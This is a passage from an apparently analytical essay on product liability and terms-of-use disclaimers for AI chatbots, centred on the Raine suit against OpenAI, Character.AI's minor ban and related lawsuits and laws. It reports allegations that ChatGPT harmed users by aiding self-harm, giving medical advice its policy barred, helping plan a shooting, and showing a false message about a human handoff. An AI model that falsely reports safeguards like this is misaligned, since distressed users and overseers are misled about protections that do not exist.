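More than 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI had tried to protect people in Adam's position. But they also make it hard to call his use unforeseeable, because OpenAI had trained the model to respond to it. Their weight depends on what ChatGPT wrote between them. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. A December update adds that the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, so outsiders may eventually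 read more of them.

### When misuse excuses a maker

California law gives the family two ways to show that a product's design was defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the harm, in which case the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To weigh these, a jury would consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

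One safer design for ChatGPT might end a conversation when a user asks about methods of self-harm. This would cost OpenAI little money, but it could cut off a distressed person who has nobody else to talk to, and it would sometimes block a novelist or nurse with a legitimate reason to ask. Another design could refuse to give the dangerous information, keep talking and alert a parent. The family doesn't have to show that any design would have been perfect.

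Failure to warn is a separate claim. A maker must warn of risks that it knew about, or that scientists could have known about, if ordinary users would not recognise them. A parent who knows that a chatbot makes factual mistakes might not know that a teenager could become emotionally dependent on it, and a term saying that output may be inaccurate doesn't warn of that dependence.

Misuse is a complete defence only in unusual cases. California's standard jury instructions require the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Like foreseeable misuse under the EU's AI Act, this test depends on what the maker could have expected people to do rather than what it permitted.

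OpenAI's own publications could hurt its case on this point, because a company that publishes information about its product's risks also helps the people who sue it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. Two months later it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Both statements came after Adam's death, so the family still has to show what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before he died.

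A user's misuse can reduce what the maker pays even if it was foreseeable. If a jury valued a loss at $5 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the maker would owe $3.5 million. A ban on that use in the terms might help persuade the jury that the user was partly at fault, particularly if the user was an adult who had read it. The argument is weaker for a child in a mental health crisis.

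### Why a warning may not be enough

A warning doesn't necessarily excuse an unsafe design. If a saw maker can fit a cheap guard that prevents most injuries, it can't just print "keep fingers away from the blade" instead. People get tired and distracted, and some never read the label. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, which courts often follow, therefore says that a maker should adopt a reasonable safer design when a warning would leave a significant risk. A warning is more useful when nobody can remove the risk without ruining the product.

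In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to let a manufacturer "define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products". Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, comes from the law and not from an agreement with the buyer. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI also probably can't avoid strict liability through its terms of use.

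*OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, a law firm's analysis, calls the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service central to the case. If it is a service, the teen's family would have to rely on negligence, where contractual limits sometimes work. The answer therefore affects how much liability a developer can shift to users through an exclusion in its terms of use.

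OpenAI's current terms show how much risk a developer might try to shift to users. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, after Adam's use, users rely on output at their "sole risk". The terms cap OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240. The terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, where a decision would set no precedent for other users.

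These limits apply only as far as the law permits, and California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. Minors in California can usually cancel a contract, and if they die, their heirs can cancel it. The Raines could therefore argue that Adam's acceptance of the terms shouldn't count against them.

One of OpenAI's current terms forbids using output about a person for purposes that could materially affect them, including medical decisions. Six days after that term took effect, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which explains users' own test results. A user who changed their diet or called a doctor because of one of these explanations would arguably have broken the terms. A court might reasonably doubt that OpenAI meant to forbid a use it was advertising.

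### What courts have decided

The Raine case has not reached trial. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with 11 others for joint management in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them, and barred further challenges to the complaints during the pause. The plaintiffs who asked for the joint proceeding expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, so a ruling on its terms of use could affect all of them.

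The proceeding has since grown. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

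Courts have ruled on a few related points:

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a chatbot app be a product? | A federal judge in Florida accepted this in 2025 for claims about the design of Character.AI's app. No ruling appears to settle it for ChatGPT |
| Does free speech protect chatbot output from these claims? | The same judge declined to hold that it does at that early stage. OpenAI and a widow are contesting the point in another Florida case |
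| Can a federal suit over ChatGPT proceed alongside a similar state suit? | Yes, a federal judge in California ruled in April 2026 |
| Can warnings about accuracy help OpenAI? | Yes, in a Georgia defamation case in 2025 |
| Does breaking the terms on age or self-harm defeat a claim of unsafe design? | No court appears to have decided |
| Did ChatGPT cause any of these deaths? | No court appears to have decided |

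The Florida ruling came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI's app lets people talk to fictional characters. The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas expressed in it. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

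The April ruling is less relevant here because Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports only that the judge refused to let a state case delay the federal one. The free-speech dispute concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow suing OpenAI says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is about foreseeability, so it would be available even if the terms had never mentioned violence.

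The Georgia case is the best evidence that a stated limit can protect a developer in court. In response to a journalist, ChatGPT generated a false claim that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had seen the warnings and soon confirmed that the story was false. A warning that the user saw and heeded is much stronger evidence for a developer than a clause in the terms of use that a distressed teenager probably never read.

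### Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat

Character.AI first tried to make its product safer for teenagers by introducing a separate model for them in late 2024 and later giving parents reports on their children's use. But in October 2025 it announced that it would stop letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited them to two hours a day, lowered the limit over the following weeks and ended their access to these conversations by 25 November.

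The company enforces this exclusion, so it had to find out which users were under 18. Its software estimates age from account information and behaviour, including the characters a person chooses. Adults mistaken for minors can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, for example with a selfie or an identity document.

Age checks miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose an app has 20 million users, 10% of them minors, and its software catches 90% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. Stricter software would catch more minors, but the app would have to ask more adults for a selfie or a passport. Even with a selfie, software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. In US government tests published in 2024, the best software was wrong by about three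 years on average.

Identity documents are more accurate, but someone has to store or process them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier. Character.AI doesn't appear to have published error rates for its checks, and there seems to be no independent count of how many minors still use open-ended chat.

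Minors can no longer chat freely with the characters, which many used for role play and creative writing, and some for company. They can still make videos and play through interactive stories by choosing from options. Suddenly losing a character could have distressed a teenager who depended on it, which is a reason for the gradual reduction. Other minors may have moved to apps with weaker protections, and the company can't tell from its records what happened to them there.

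Character.AI's choice fits the earlier arithmetic, which suggested that a developer would block a group when the group was small and disclaimers gave little legal protection. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its users, and the Florida ruling had shown that a claim of unsafe design could survive an early challenge. But parents, journalists and regulators were also pressing the company, and open-ended conversation with invented companions may be especially hard to make safe for children. The timing doesn't show which of these mattered most.

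### OpenAI keeps its teenage users

OpenAI chose to keep serving teenagers and add protections. It announced parental controls a week after the Raine family sued and released them at the end of September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as memory and voice. OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager is in serious distress.

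The parental controls work only if a family sets them up, so they don't protect a teenager who hides their use of ChatGPT. A teenager can also unlink the account, though the parent gets a notice. In January 2026 OpenAI therefore began predicting which users are under 18 from signs such as the account's age, when the person is active and the age they gave. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which reduce content such as sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults can remove the restrictions by submitting a selfie.

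The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would give them the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since, but it hasn't published an error rate, so nobody outside the company can tell. The model did better with under-18s than its predecessor in the GPT-6 Astra system card's tests, but that doesn't help a teenager whom the system takes for an adult.

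These measures are an attempt at earned coverage, though OpenAI hasn't shown that they reduce harm to teenagers. They also partly meet the Raine family's requests. Parents can now see and limit a teenager's use, but OpenAI still doesn't verify every user's age or require proof of a parent's permission.

In another suit in the joint proceeding, the parents of Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no such handoff took place, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If that is true, the message described a protection that the product did not have. Such a message can mislead users, just as a written exclusion can mislead a regulator.

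### When the marketing contradicts the terms

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive trade practices. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and handle a family firm's staffing problems. It also describes posts that promote ChatGPT for managing health care. It alleges that the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

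OpenAI's terms do disclose this, so the dispute is partly about where a company has to state a limit. Few people who watch an advertisement about a farm will read the terms. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes a similar view of companies that exclude a use in their terms and promote it elsewhere. OpenAI can answer that most adults know chatbots make mistakes, and that an advertisement needn't list every fault.

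Florida also alleges that OpenAI tells parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and that tens of thousands of children under 13, the minimum age in the terms, use it in the state. If the estimate is right, the age limit does not keep many children out. Eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states treat the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a false appearance of safety. An age rating can therefore hurt a developer in court as well as help it, because it implies that the product suits everyone above that age.

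Two private lawsuits test the limits on medical advice. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In the other suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

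OpenAI could argue that both users broke its rules, because its October 2025 policy barred tailored medical advice without a licensed professional. But a user can only get such advice if ChatGPT gives it. If ChatGPT readily gives advice that the policy forbids, the plaintiffs may be able to use the policy to show that OpenAI recognised the danger and left ChatGPT able to cause harm.

### Disclaimers under two newer laws

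US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would remove the uncertainty in cases like Raine. A court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks. The bill would also presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18, which matters because developers sometimes argue that they needn't warn of obvious dangers. It would restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

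The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and the harm it covers includes medically recognised damage to mental health. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the maker's presentation and instructions, but also how people can reasonably be expected to use the product.

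The directive's preamble says that foreseeable use can include children's predictable behaviour, and that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer that writes "adults only" on a chatbot popular with 14-year-olds would therefore struggle to rely on those words. A contract also can't limit or exclude the maker's liability to an injured person.

Stated scope still has some effect under the directive. An honest description can change how much safety people are entitled to expect, and a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive mainly prevents a developer from using a disclaimer as a complete defence. In the transcription example, a disclaimer that removed none of the liability would always earn the company less than testing.

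### Disclaimers that no disclosure law required

OpenAI's terms on self-harm, parental permission and reliance on output are contract terms that it can use to suspend accounts and defend itself in lawsuits. It didn't write them to comply with a law requiring it to disclose ChatGPT's scope. The Raine case therefore can't show that disclosure mandates cause developers to narrow their stated scope, and it suggests that worry about liability is enough to make them add exclusions.

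Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to disclose to users that such chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". An operator must give this warning even if it has tested its chatbot carefully with teenagers, so the warning tells parents little about any particular product. A developer might also cite it in court as proof that it warned them, much as the plaintiffs in the 2002 case against FDA cited the disclaimers on drug labels. Besides this disclosure, SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services.

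Developers' response to the new EU directive could show why they ban certain uses in their terms. From 9 December, these bans can no longer exclude liability for new products in the EU. OpenAI already has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If developers keep the same bans in their European terms after that date, they presumably want them for other reasons, such as closing abusive accounts or showing that a user was partly at fault. If they drop the bans in Europe but keep them in the United States, protection from lawsuits was probably the main purpose.
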